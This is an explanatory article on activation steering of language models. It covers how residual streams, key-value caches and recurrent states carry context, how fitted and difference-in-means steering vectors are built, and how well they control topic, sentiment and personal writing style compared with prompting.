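# Steering a language model through its internal state instead of its prompt: how well it controls style and topic

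## What internal state is, and how a prompt sets it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It generates text by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. People usually control it with a prompt such as "write formally" or "tell a story about the sea", which makes formal or maritime words more likely. Steering through internal state means changing the numbers the model holds while it processes and generates text, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have tried this since 2019, first on small recurrent networks and later on chat models with billions of parameters. The practical question is how well it controls a text's topic and style, given that a plain instruction often works.

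### Where a model holds its context

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers added. An addition stays unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. The latest token's activation after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

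Attention moves information between tokens. At every layer, the model computes query, key and value vectors for each token. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the newest token's residual stream. The keys and values of past tokens stay fixed, so the model stores them for reuse in the key-value cache (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*). The cache holds an entry for every past token at every layer, so it grows with the text.

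RWKV and Mamba, two families of recurrent model, have no growing store. They compress everything they have read into a recurrent state of fixed size and update it at every token. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, list the update rules of a dozen such models. The one for Mamba-2 is among the simplest:

new state = decay × old state + (value × key)

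The decay is a number below one that the model computes from the current token. "Value × key" is the grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. RWKV-7 uses a more elaborate rule that can also replace what the state holds under a particular key. Each of its layers has several heads, which are units that work in parallel, and each head's state is a 64 × 64 grid. The 2.9-billion-parameter version has 32 layers of 40 heads, so its state holds about 5.2 million numbers, however many tokens it has read. RWKV-7 also blends each token's vector with the previous token's, so a complete saved copy of the state must include the previous token's vectors too. The state is all zeros before the first token, unless someone supplies a different starting state.

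### Loading a prompt's state is prompting

Earlier text can affect the next prediction only through these stored numbers. If someone saves the cache or recurrent state that a prompt leaves behind and loads it later, the model is in the same state as if it had read the prompt again. Companies offer this as a way to reduce costs. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a guide for developers, describes keeping the key-value cache of a long prompt in memory between requests, and states that the response is identical to the one without caching.

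In exact arithmetic, a model must compute the same result with its cache on or off. But computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) tested three open models on school mathematics problems with the cache on and off. The two runs produced different tokens in every case in 16-bit arithmetic, but the differences in wording disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

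In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) built two caches for each of 200 science questions, one token by token and the other from the same tokens in a single pass. Exact copies of a cache always produced identical continuations. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two construction methods led to different continuations for 166 questions, although accuracy differed by only about one point. Lorup then swapped complete caches between the two runs and left everything else unchanged. The text followed the cache it received in all 24 of the diverging cases he had picked, and in all 43 cases on a later version of the model. Since both caches came from the same words, they differed only by rounding, and swapping them transferred even the effects of that rounding.

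Loading the exact state a prompt produces therefore gives the same control as the prompt, with less computation. Only a state that differs from the one a prompt produces can have a new effect. Ways to make one include averaging the states of two prompts (interpolation), shifting a state in some direction, generating a state with a second network, and training one. RWKV's *State Tuning Tutorial* describes a training procedure that adjusts only the starting state and saves it as a file, which users load alongside the unchanged model. The file works only with that model, so a prompt is easier to reuse with other models.

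Steering through internal state takes more work than prompting, but it has several advantages. A user can write "slightly formal" or "very formal", but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompting offers no explicit way to adjust a behaviour continuously. The size of an added vector is a number, so it can be adjusted this way. An added vector also takes up no room in the context. A loaded transformer cache does, since later tokens still attend to its entries, and Anthropic counts cached tokens as input. The result of one calculation can be reused for thousands of later requests. Steering can also help when the target is hard to put into words, as when a person owns fifty pages by an author but has no good description of what makes them sound alike. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) notes that a prompt which produces the wanted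 behaviour consistently can be difficult to write, or may not exist.

### Adding a vector

Heyman and Vandeputte also show that one can treat a prompt as an addition to the model's activations. They took a reply that the model wrote under a steering prompt, ran it through the model again without that prompt, and subtracted the resulting activations from the original ones. The difference is what the prompt contributed at each token. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

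Most steering methods put something much cruder in its place:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The most common way to compute v is difference-in-means. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes collecting pairs of responses to the same prompts, one showing the target behaviour and the other lacking it, and recording the activations for both at a chosen layer. Subtracting the second response's activations from the first's and averaging the differences over all pairs gives v. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away.

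Suppose that activations had only two entries, and that a model had answered two questions, each once formally and once casually:

| | Formal reply | Casual reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Question 2 | (6, 5) | (3, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Average | (5, 3) | (2, 3) | **v = (3, 0)** |

The second entry fell in one pair and rose in the other, so the changes cancel. A new activation h = (2, 3) becomes (3.5, 3) at α = 0.5 and (5, 3) at α = 1. At α = −1 it becomes (−1, 3), which pushes the model towards casual writing. At α = 10 it becomes (32, 3), which is far from anything in the table, so the later layers receive an input unlike their usual ones.

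The recipe keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of replies, including unintended ones. If the formal replies had all dealt with law and the second entry tracked legal content, pairs such as (4, 3) and (1, 1) would give v = (3, 2), and steering towards formality would also push the text towards law. Separate targets can also produce almost the same vector. *VIAS* (2026), which steers a model towards several organisational values at once, notes that reweighting two vectors that lie along the same line cannot create a new direction.

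### When the change happens

The timing of an intervention matters about as much as its direction. With a recurrent model, one can set the state once, before the model reads anything. The prompt and the reply then update that state, and decay shrinks the starting state's direct contribution. If decay multiplied that contribution by a constant 0.99 per token, about 37% of it would remain after 100 tokens. However, the words already written under the starting state's influence may keep the style going.

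A second option is to edit the stored context once, after the model has read the prompt. In Belitsky and colleagues' method, the transformer processes the prompt normally, the user adds steering vectors to one token's stored keys and values at every layer, and generation continues without further edits. The third option, which is what most people mean by activation steering, is to add the vector to the residual stream at every generated token. The push then never fades, but its effect varies. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the layers that follow.

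Belitsky and colleagues argue that when the same addition is made at every token, small changes build up. A change at one layer alters every layer above it, and later tokens attend to the altered states and then receive the addition again. The cached keys and values of past tokens do not pass through the layers again, so they expect a single edit there to be steadier. The argument is sensible, but their main tests measured accuracy on reasoning questions, which provides little evidence about tone or subject.

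Steering too strongly, or oversteering, makes the text repeat itself, lose sense or ignore the request. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) steered the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment. At low strength nothing changed, and at high strength the output kept repeating itself about bitter taste. When he steered towards positive sentiment, "the desserts were very bland" turned into "very tasty" and stayed intact at the highest strength he shows. The usable range of strengths evidently differs between targets, even when they are opposite directions along a single line.

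*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the same trade-off for personas, using strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout that range. A minority of traits, mostly those involving format and style, gained from stronger steering. There is no accepted way to choose the strength α in advance, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls current practice ad hoc. One workable procedure, in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), starts at 15 and lowers it one step at a time until the repetition stops.

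### Scoring style, topic and coherence

Style is how a text is written, including its tone, register, persona and format. Topic is what the text is about, or the theme that runs through a story. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026), which steers models that write by gradually filling in masked text, treats style (formal or informal writing) and topic (sports or business news) as separate attributes. Coherence is another target. Yang and colleagues score two parts of it, fluency and relevance to the request, separately from 0 to 2, because a well-written answer to a different question should get 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance.

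The measuring tool that takes the least compute is a classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories such as formal and informal. It is fast and gives the same text the same result every time. But it measures only what it was trained to detect, so a classifier that relies on sports vocabulary can give its highest score to the word "goal" repeated forty times.

Most recent work therefore uses a model judge, a second language model that reads the output and scores it against written criteria. Judges are good at detecting corrupted text but less reliable in close comparisons. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge sorted steered answers into normal, on-target and corrupted, and matched human labels 94% of the time. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used two judges from different model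 families to choose between steered and baseline answers, with ties allowed, and they agreed on 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons. Rewording the judge's instructions shifted individual verdicts by a similar amount, so a judge's average over many texts is more reliable than its verdict on any one. *MetaSteer* (2026) raises another concern, that in steering research one model often both generates the outputs and grades them. Its own check found fairly good agreement between judge and human, about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it used only 50 outputs and one annotator.

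Human ratings are an imperfect standard for measuring style because people don't always agree about it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model to write requests more as real users do, and thirty people rated 200 of the requests for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave out information. The average human rating rose steadily with steering strength, from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and the automated judge's average also rose. The correlation between the judge and the humans was 0.798 for brevity but only 0.439 for informality. The humans also agreed with one another much less about informality (0.432, against 0.800 for brevity, where 1 means complete agreement), so some of the judge's apparent error is probably due to informality being a vague target.

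Many experiments have measured coherence with perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower perplexity means more predictable words. This measure is unreliable when steering is too strong, because the model can start repeating itself, and repetitive text can score better than good prose. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) inserted meaningless repetition into ordinary sentences, and their perplexity improved. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that perplexity did not match coherence in steered text, and attributes this to repetition, since after twenty copies of a token a twenty-first is easy to predict. *RangeSWA* (2026) combines perplexity with vocabulary diversity and a count of repeated four-word sequences, which would catch repetition but not a fluent reply that ignores the question.

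## Fitting a vector that makes a model write a chosen sentence

The narrowest target for a steering method is one exact sentence. It is also the easiest to score, because comparing two strings takes no classifier or judge. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) tested whether, for any chosen sentence, some vector makes an already trained language model write it. They were interested in such vectors because a second network (an encoder) could then turn a task's input into a vector, and the language model could write out the answer. They left the encoder for later work.

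### How the fitting works

Their models were LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network in which each layer carries two vectors from token to token, the hidden state and the cell state. The largest had two layers of 1,024 units, so its whole state came to 4,096 numbers. They trained it on 50 million sentences of news and then froze its weights. From then on they added the same vector z to the state at every step:

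new state = f(old state + z, token)

Here f is the model's ordinary update rule. The researchers expected z's information to fade more slowly this way than if they added z only at the start.

Finding z works like training a network, except that z is the only thing that changes:

1. Start with a random z.
2. Run the target sentence through the model with z added, and note the probability the model gives to each correct next token.
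3. Add up the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. Calculate how each entry of z affects the sum, and change z so as to raise it.
5. Repeat until the sum stops rising.

For a sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, the search is for the z that maximises

log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁, z)

Suppose that before fitting, the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a sentence. It would then write the sentence one time in a hundred. Fitting the vector pushes all three probabilities towards 1.

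During fitting, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens. In the test, it receives only z and must generate the whole sentence and stop in the right place. This is harder because after one wrong token, the later ones are rarely right.

Subramani and colleagues tested 100 news sentences that the model had not trained on, with ten random starts for each. With 4,096 entries in z, as many as in the state itself, the large model scored 99.0 out of 100 on exact match. The score fell to 67.5 with 1,024 entries and 12.5 with 128. It also fell, to 94.5, when z was larger than the state, with 8,192 entries. Smaller models also scored lower, even with a vector the size of their own state: 87.0 for a model with half as many units per layer and 64.5 for one with a quarter as many. In most of these settings, recovery fell to zero for sentences longer than about 30 tokens, but the large model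 with a full-size vector stayed above 80.

The model's knowledge of English helps it reproduce the sentence, so z has to supply only what the model would not have guessed, rather than the whole text. When z was fitted to strings of random tokens, the model reproduced many short strings exactly, but recovery dropped quickly beyond about 25 tokens. The model reproduced transcripts of TED talks, which are quite unlike news, almost perfectly.

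The fitting was sensitive to the choice of optimiser and needed a slow one, nonlinear conjugate gradient. Adam, the optimiser most people use for neural networks, recovered almost nothing. The authors concluded that a simple encoder would probably not work without modification.

### The same test on GPT-2

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) repeated the experiment on the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. The paper introduced the term "steering vector", which then meant a vector that makes the model write one exact sentence. The objective was the same, but this time the Adam optimizer worked, within 500 steps. The test set was 256 sentences of up to 128 words from films, books, news and Wikipedia. The score was BLEU, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words and reaches 100 when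 two texts are identical.

| Where they added the vector | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 34.0 | not reported |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| All layers | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Just before the output | 6.7 | not reported |

A fixed vector added just before the output fails because it raises or lowers each word's score by the same amount at every step. This can make "sandwich" more likely but can't place it specifically as the fourth word. A vector added in the middle of the network works because the remaining layers can combine it with the words so far. Adding it once, at the first token, is enough because the key-value cache carries its effects to later tokens.

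As with the LSTM, larger vectors worked better. BLEU rose from 43.4 with 192 entries to 83.3 with 384 and 100 with 768, and the smaller vectors failed mainly on longer sentences. Subramani and colleagues also tried placing fitted vectors in front of the text, as if they were words of a prompt. One such vector scored 81.7 and fifty scored 98.5, still slightly worse than one vector in the middle layers.

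A 768-entry vector takes 1,536 bytes in 16-bit numbers, more than the 900 or so bytes that a 128-word sentence takes as plain text. Still, it is surprising that a model can reproduce the sentence from the vector without being trained to do so.

The vectors fitted to a given sentence also lay close together. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight vectors fitted from different random starts produced the sentence. The average of the eight still produced it almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4.

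### Points between two sentences

Interpolating between two vectors means computing z(t) = (1 − t)z₁ + t·z₂ as t goes from 0 to 1. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, had already done this with a different kind of system. They trained an encoder LSTM, which compressed a sentence into a vector called its code, together with a decoder LSTM, which wrote a sentence from the code. Their decoder was therefore trained to write from codes, whereas GPT-2 was trained without steering vectors.

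They compared a plain autoencoder with a variational one. A plain autoencoder is trained only to reproduce its input, so nothing in its training concerns the space between codes. A variational autoencoder turns each sentence into a small cloud of possible codes, and the decoder has to rebuild the sentence from a random point in that cloud. A penalty pulls all the clouds towards the same standard bell curve, so that they leave few gaps in the space.

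| | Plain autoencoder (Bowman and colleagues) | Variational autoencoder (Bowman and colleagues) | GPT-2 vectors (Subramani and colleagues, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | i went to the store to buy some groceries | he was silent for a long moment | four peaks also offers great food too |
| Between | horses are to buy any groceries | it was quiet for a moment | four years ago |
| Between | horses the favorite any animal | it was dark and cold | when you're young |
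| End | horses are my favorite animal | it was my turn | when you are that young, you simply don't know any better |

The variational model wrote grammatical sentences all along the line, and neighbouring sentences often shared a topic. But its test was easier because its endpoints were random points from the bell curve rather than the codes of two chosen sentences. It was also bad at reproducing its input. Given a sentence about looking at the setting sun, it returned "they were laughing at the same time." Bowman and colleagues found that the codes mostly captured the number of words and their parts of speech, along with some topic. Sentences with opposite sentiment could have similar codes, which is a problem for controlling tone.

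GPT-2 stayed fluent between the endpoints and reproduced the endpoints exactly, so it seems to combine the advantages of both autoencoders. But the evidence is two pairs of sentences. In the pair above, the middle ("four years ago") has little to do with either the restaurant tip or the remark about youth. The other pair ran from "all was hot and good" to a complaint that a turkey sandwich was "kinda blah", and at t = 0.7 the model wrote that the sandwich was "pretty darn good". The topic had changed but the sentiment had not, so the two did not change at the same point along the line.

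Only 5 of 24 vectors sampled at random, using the mean and spread of 4,000 fitted ones, produced full sentences. Most of the others produced a single word, such as "kitchen" or "nomnomnom". A random vector with the same mean and spread as the fitted ones is therefore usually unusable, although vectors between two good ones may work.

### Changing sentiment by arithmetic

If the vectors encode meaning, adding and subtracting them should change meaning in predictable ways. There was some reason to expect this. Similarity between two sentences' vectors had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of how similar the sentences were, against 0.26 for an average of GPT-2's own activations. (A model that other researchers had trained to compare sentences reached 0.77.)

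Subramani and colleagues fitted vectors to 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews and averaged each group. To rewrite a new review, they fitted a vector to it and added the difference between the averages, multiplied by a steering strength α:

z_new = z_review + α(z̄_target − z̄_source)

A classifier checked whether the sentiment had flipped, and BLEU measured how much of the original wording remained. The results were comparable to those of several autoencoders built for such editing, and were still competitive with only ten examples per class. Methods adapted from machine translation did considerably better, though they used the full training set.

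Control was uneven in the printed examples. "I highly recommend this place!" stayed unchanged until α reached 2, when it became "i was very disappointed." A review calling something delicious became one about having "a very bad night", which has the right sentiment but a different subject. A complaint about wanting to give zero stars lost the word "zero" at α = 0.5 and then stayed the same up to α = 2. The paper reports that turning negative reviews positive worked better than the reverse.

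They then tried 19 other rewriting tasks at α = 0.25, scoring each output by its overlap with a correct rewrite. The method scored 0.67 for turning active sentences into passive ones, against 0.84 for the best specialised system, and 0.77 for emphasising an adjective, against 0.68 for the best rival. These scores probably overstate how well the method works. All the positive reviews printed in the paper came back unchanged at α = 0.5 and α = 1, and when a task needs only a small edit, returning the input unchanged gives a high overlap.

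In the 2022 examples, most reviews flip sentiment at some steering strength, but that strength differs between reviews, and other content often changes too. Looking back in 2026, Subramani writes that a single direction can flip sentiment reliably, which is a stronger claim than these examples support.

### From one sentence to a style

Subramani now distinguishes exact steering, towards one sequence of words, from concept steering, towards a property such as positive sentiment. The fitting objective covers only exact steering, because it measures how likely z makes one string and not how z affects any other text. But a style has to hold across many texts and requests. He says there was "no guarantee" that the 2019 vectors would be useful for anything beyond single sequences.

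Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, fitted one input vector per text and reported that Llama-3.1-8B could recover up to 1,568 tokens from it, or 792 tokens of random words. The method also worked on Mamba, a recurrent model. However, they measured accuracy while supplying the correct earlier words. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, made the model write from such vectors without this help, average accuracy fell to 40%, because an error in the first or second token ruined everything after it. They fixed this by fitting the text one token at a time, and recovered about 1,440 tokens without a mistake.

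So a vector exists for nearly any passage of moderate length, but these vectors are of little use for anything else. Kuratov and colleagues fitted many vectors to the same 64-token passage and found them scattered, often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Every line they checked between two vectors for the same passage included points where the model made errors in reproducing it. The GPT-2 vectors, by contrast, formed tight clusters. The two experiments used different models and text lengths and injected the vectors in different places, so it's hard to say which of these made the difference.

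The scatter suggests that the encoder the 2019 paper had put off would be hard to train. In work on *CoRoVA* (2025), a code-completion system, a network trained to predict such vectors from text could only memorise a small set, and slightly changing a vector often produced completely different text. Tarasov and colleagues also placed a fitted vector in front of ordinary test questions. Accuracy dropped moderately on multiple-choice questions and collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write its answers, even with the original text still in the context. A vector can evidently make a model produce a passage without giving it anything like an understanding of that passage. Steering in general also doesn't have to imitate a prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no text prompt exactly produces a given steered state.

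Averaging many fitted vectors might still cancel what is peculiar to each sentence and keep the style they share. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model*, tested this on Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. They averaged the vectors fitted to sentences in one style and subtracted the average for the other styles. They then did the same with activations recorded while the model read such sentences. On open-ended questions, the recorded activations changed sentiment more strongly, and the fitted vectors were more prone to produce nonsense, including a character sketch that turned into "sadly sadly sadly". Fitting vectors for the Yelp reviews took about 150 hours, even with sentences limited to 50 characters, while recording activations took at most 8.

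Recorded activations could carry over the topic of the text they came from. When the positive vector came from restaurant reviews, the model answered a question about family life in 1980 with an account full of delicious meals. Subramani notes that researchers still went on to use activations for concept steering. The simplest versions needed only the difference between the activations from two prompts.

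## Adding the difference between two prompts to steer topic and style

Activation Addition computes a steering vector from two short prompts, without training or a dataset. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues developed it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,600 numbers per activation. The prompts could be single words such as "Love" and "Hate", and the researchers found most of their working pairs within minutes.

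### How Activation Addition works

1. Choose one prompt for the target and another for its opposite, or for nothing in particular. Pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record every token's activation just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second prompt's activations from the first's, token by token.
4. Multiply the differences by the steering strength.
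5. Run the model on the user's prompt. Just before the same layer, add the result to the activations of the first few tokens.
6. Let the model carry on as usual.

The calculation gives one vector per token of the steering prompts, so a one-word pair changes only the beginning of the user's prompt. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary model whose activations are single numbers:

| Before layer 6 | Start-of-text marker | First word | Second word | Third word |
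|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt: "I love dogs" | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| Steering prompt: "wedding" | −10 | 36 | | |
| Sum at strength 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |

This example leaves out the subtraction. In practice, both steering prompts begin with the same marker, so the marker's activations cancel and the change applies only to the words after it.

The key-value cache carries the effect to later tokens, so the model needs no further edits while it writes. Adding the vector later in the prompt steered the output more strongly, but adding it to the last token reliably broke the syntax.

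The subtraction was important. When Turner and colleagues added the activations for "Love" alone, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with insults. When they added "Love" minus "Hate", it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Presumably the activations for "Love" contain much that any one-word prompt would produce, and subtracting those for "Hate" removes it.

The researchers added the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at a strength of 10, which made it nearly ten times the size of the activations already there. It therefore supplied about 90% of what the next layers received at those positions. Random vectors of that size left the text about as coherent as before, so GPT-2-XL tolerates considerable disturbance near the start of a prompt.

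### Weddings and other topics

Most of the topic tests used a vector made by subtracting the activations for a space from those for "weddings". Turner and colleagues added this vector at one layer at a time, generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer, and counted words such as "bride" and "marry". The vector worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. *gpt2 steering paper announcement*, a summary by the same team, reports an average of nearly 1.8 wedding words per 40-token continuation. The effect weakened at later layers and had almost disappeared by layer 35 of 48.

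A single use of "married" counts as a success here, and the researchers chose a prompt that makes it easy for the model to mention a wedding. Their results were less impressive in a broader test, where they tried one-word vectors for a range of topics on the prompt "Did you know that" and asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 100 continuations was about the topic. Steering raised the share of on-topic continuations by 5–20% for every topic except art, where it did not help.

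One might suspect that the vector does no more than slip an extra word into the prompt. To check, the researchers compared it with putting the word "weddings" in front of ordinary web sentences, and measured how perplexity changed:

| Perplexity relative to the plain model | Wedding sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| "weddings" in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

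The extra word and the vector both made wedding sentences easier to predict, but the extra word also made unrelated sentences 13% harder to predict, while the vector did not. A stray word is a poor prompt, so this is weak evidence against prompting in general, but it shows that the vector works differently from an inserted word. A test with anger also shows this. The researchers took the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" from before the first layer and added their difference at layer 20, and the text became barely angrier. The layers in between evidently compute most of what makes the vector effective.

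The wedding vector did little harm to the model's factual recall. Turner and colleagues gave the model 29,774 short prompts such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the right answer is "water". With or without the vector, the right answer was the model's first guess about 10% of the time and among its top 100 about half the time. This result covers only one vector, and other attempts at steering failed. At strength 100, a vector made from two sentences about weddings produced broken text. Another pair, meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose, produced gibberish, so the method could steer the model toward a theme but not make it follow a rule. The successful outputs printed in the paper are the best of three attempts.

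The paper reports results for five pairs on the larger Llama-13B, and three failed, including the one for anger. All five reused the layer and strength from GPT-2-XL, so some of the failed pairs might have worked after retuning.

### Sentiment, and what it cost in fluency

A later version of the paper also tested whether the model could continue each of 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment, as judged by a classifier. The vector was "Love" minus "Hate", or the reverse. The table gives results for OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. PREADD, a rival method, runs the model with and without an extra prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of next-word predictions.

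| | Turned negative | Perplexity | Turned positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| Prompt | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
| Activation Addition | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| PREADD | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |

Activation Addition changed the sentiment more often than no steering did. Llama-3-8B's continuations turned positive in 66.9% of cases, up from 41.7% without steering. However, perplexity more than doubled, from 6.1 to 15.2, and the continuations became less similar in content to the reviews they continued, dropping from 0.426 to 0.275 on a scale where 1 is identical.

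The comparison with prompting overstates steering's advantage. OPT was not trained to follow instructions, and asking it for a positive continuation made a positive continuation less likely. The perplexities are also not fully comparable, because Turner and colleagues let the model choose only among its most likely next words, while the figures they took from other papers came from sampling over all words. Sampling over all words makes text less predictable with any method. On a newer model, Llama-3-8B, prompting did better than steering. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average personality-control score of 8.39 for a simple prompt and 8.20 for Activation Addition.

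### Averaging over many examples of a style

Konen and colleagues replaced the pair of prompts with labelled collections of text: 542,000 positive and negative restaurant reviews from Yelp, 5,000 Reddit comments sorted into six emotions, and 18,395 Shakespearean sentences with modern translations. They subtracted the average activation for the other styles from each style's own average, then added the result at layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B while the model answered questions. Fitting vectors to single sentences was slower and gave them only 470 usable vectors for the reviews, 89 for the emotions and 491 for Shakespeare.

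The first test measured how well a simple classifier could recognise the style from the vectors alone, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Shakespearean against modern English, recorded activations scored 0.96 and fitted vectors 0.80. For emotion, fitted vectors scored higher when both methods used the same 89 comments (0.82 against 0.74), and activations scored higher, at 0.90, only with far more comments. The advantage of activations in steering emotion also depended on the amount of data. A style vector built from the activations of only those 89 comments pushed answers towards joy whatever the target emotion was, and produced almost no disgust.

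The steering tests used 49 open questions and 50 factual ones. Factual answers barely changed, since a question like "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" leaves little room for sentiment or emotion. On the open questions, sentiment and emotion both moved towards the target, and positive sentiment was easier to produce than negative. The evidence for Shakespearean style is a single example, in which the model, steered at strength 1.6, defined happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow".

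The strength at which text broke down varied a lot. When asked to review headphones, the model was enthusiastic at a strength of 1.2 and wrote only "great great great" at 1.9. The fitted emotion vectors failed at 0.75 and above, although they seemed to work for four of the six emotions when judged by the classifier's scores. The researchers found the problem only when they read the outputs, many of which were strings of emotion words.

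The prompt comparison added "Write the answer in a positive manner" to each question, replacing "positive" with the target sentiment or emotion as needed. This barely changed sentiment but had a substantially larger effect on emotion. The comparison used only one wording and an early model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### A vector for one person's writing

The Yelp vectors had carried food into unrelated answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, reduced this problem by comparing texts on the same subject. Suppose that a user has written headlines for a hundred articles. For each article, they had GPT-3.5 write a generic headline too. They then ran Llama-2-7B-chat on the article followed by the user's headline, and again on the article followed by the generic one, and recorded the last token's activation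 each time. The user's style vector is the average difference:

v = average of [h(article + user's headline) − h(article + generic headline)]

Both headlines are about the same article, so most of the subject matter should cancel out. The researchers added v to every token the model generated, at one layer, and chose the layer and strength using separate data. Layers from about the fifteenth onwards worked best.

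They compared this with two common ways to personalise a model. Retrieval puts two relevant pieces of the user's earlier writing into the prompt. Fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights for each user. The scores below are ROUGE-L multiplied by 100. ROUGE-L measures how much of the user's real text the output reproduces in the same order. The retrieval scores are from the better of two versions.

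| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Style vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 20.56 | 20.35 | 20.38 | **20.60** |
| Reddit posts | 12.99 | 12.56 | 13.03 | **13.61** |
| Product reviews | 13.80 | 13.91 | 13.64 | **14.48** |
| News headlines | 3.98 | 4.03 | 4.07 | **4.11** |
| Scholarly titles | 10.86 | 9.19 | 11.00 | **13.66** |
| Tweets | 25.06 | 25.71 | 23.41 | **28.27** |

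The style vector scored highest on every task, but its gain over the unpersonalised model ranged from 0.2% for abstracts to 25.8% for scholarly titles. Retrieval and fine-tuning often scored below the unpersonalised model, so they were weak baselines. Word overlap is also a rough measure of style, because an output can match the user's tone in different words.

The paper's main example illustrates what the vector captures. One user liked headlines such as "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer". The tokens in the user's old headlines closest to the vector included the colon, "for" and "ips" (from "tips"). For a new article, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents", while the plain model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use". When the researchers rewrote the old headlines to end in exclamation marks and recomputed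 the vector, the model's new headline also ended in one.

These are habits of punctuation and phrasing, which show clearly in a headline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may mix someone's vocabulary, sentence structure and way of organising a text, and that people write differently in emails and on social media. Part of the gain may also come from sounding less like GPT-3.5 in general, because every user's vector points from GPT-3.5's writing towards a human's. Steering with another user's vector would have separated this general effect from the effect of matching the individual user's style.

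The savings in storage and time are easier to establish. A user's vector takes up 0.01 megabytes, about 1/1,700 of the space of one user's fine-tuned weights. For news headlines, preparing the vector took 22 seconds, compared with 123 for fine-tuning. Retrieval took about one second to prepare, but its longer prompts made each headline slower to write (12.5 seconds, compared with 10.3).

### Reading the vector before the behaviour appears

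Konen and colleagues recorded activations while the model read text in the target style, and Zhang and colleagues recorded them after such text ended. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue that these are usually the wrong points at which to record. An activation recorded after a cheerful sentence reflects what the model has just read, so to make it write cheerfully, they recommend recording the activation when it is about to do so.

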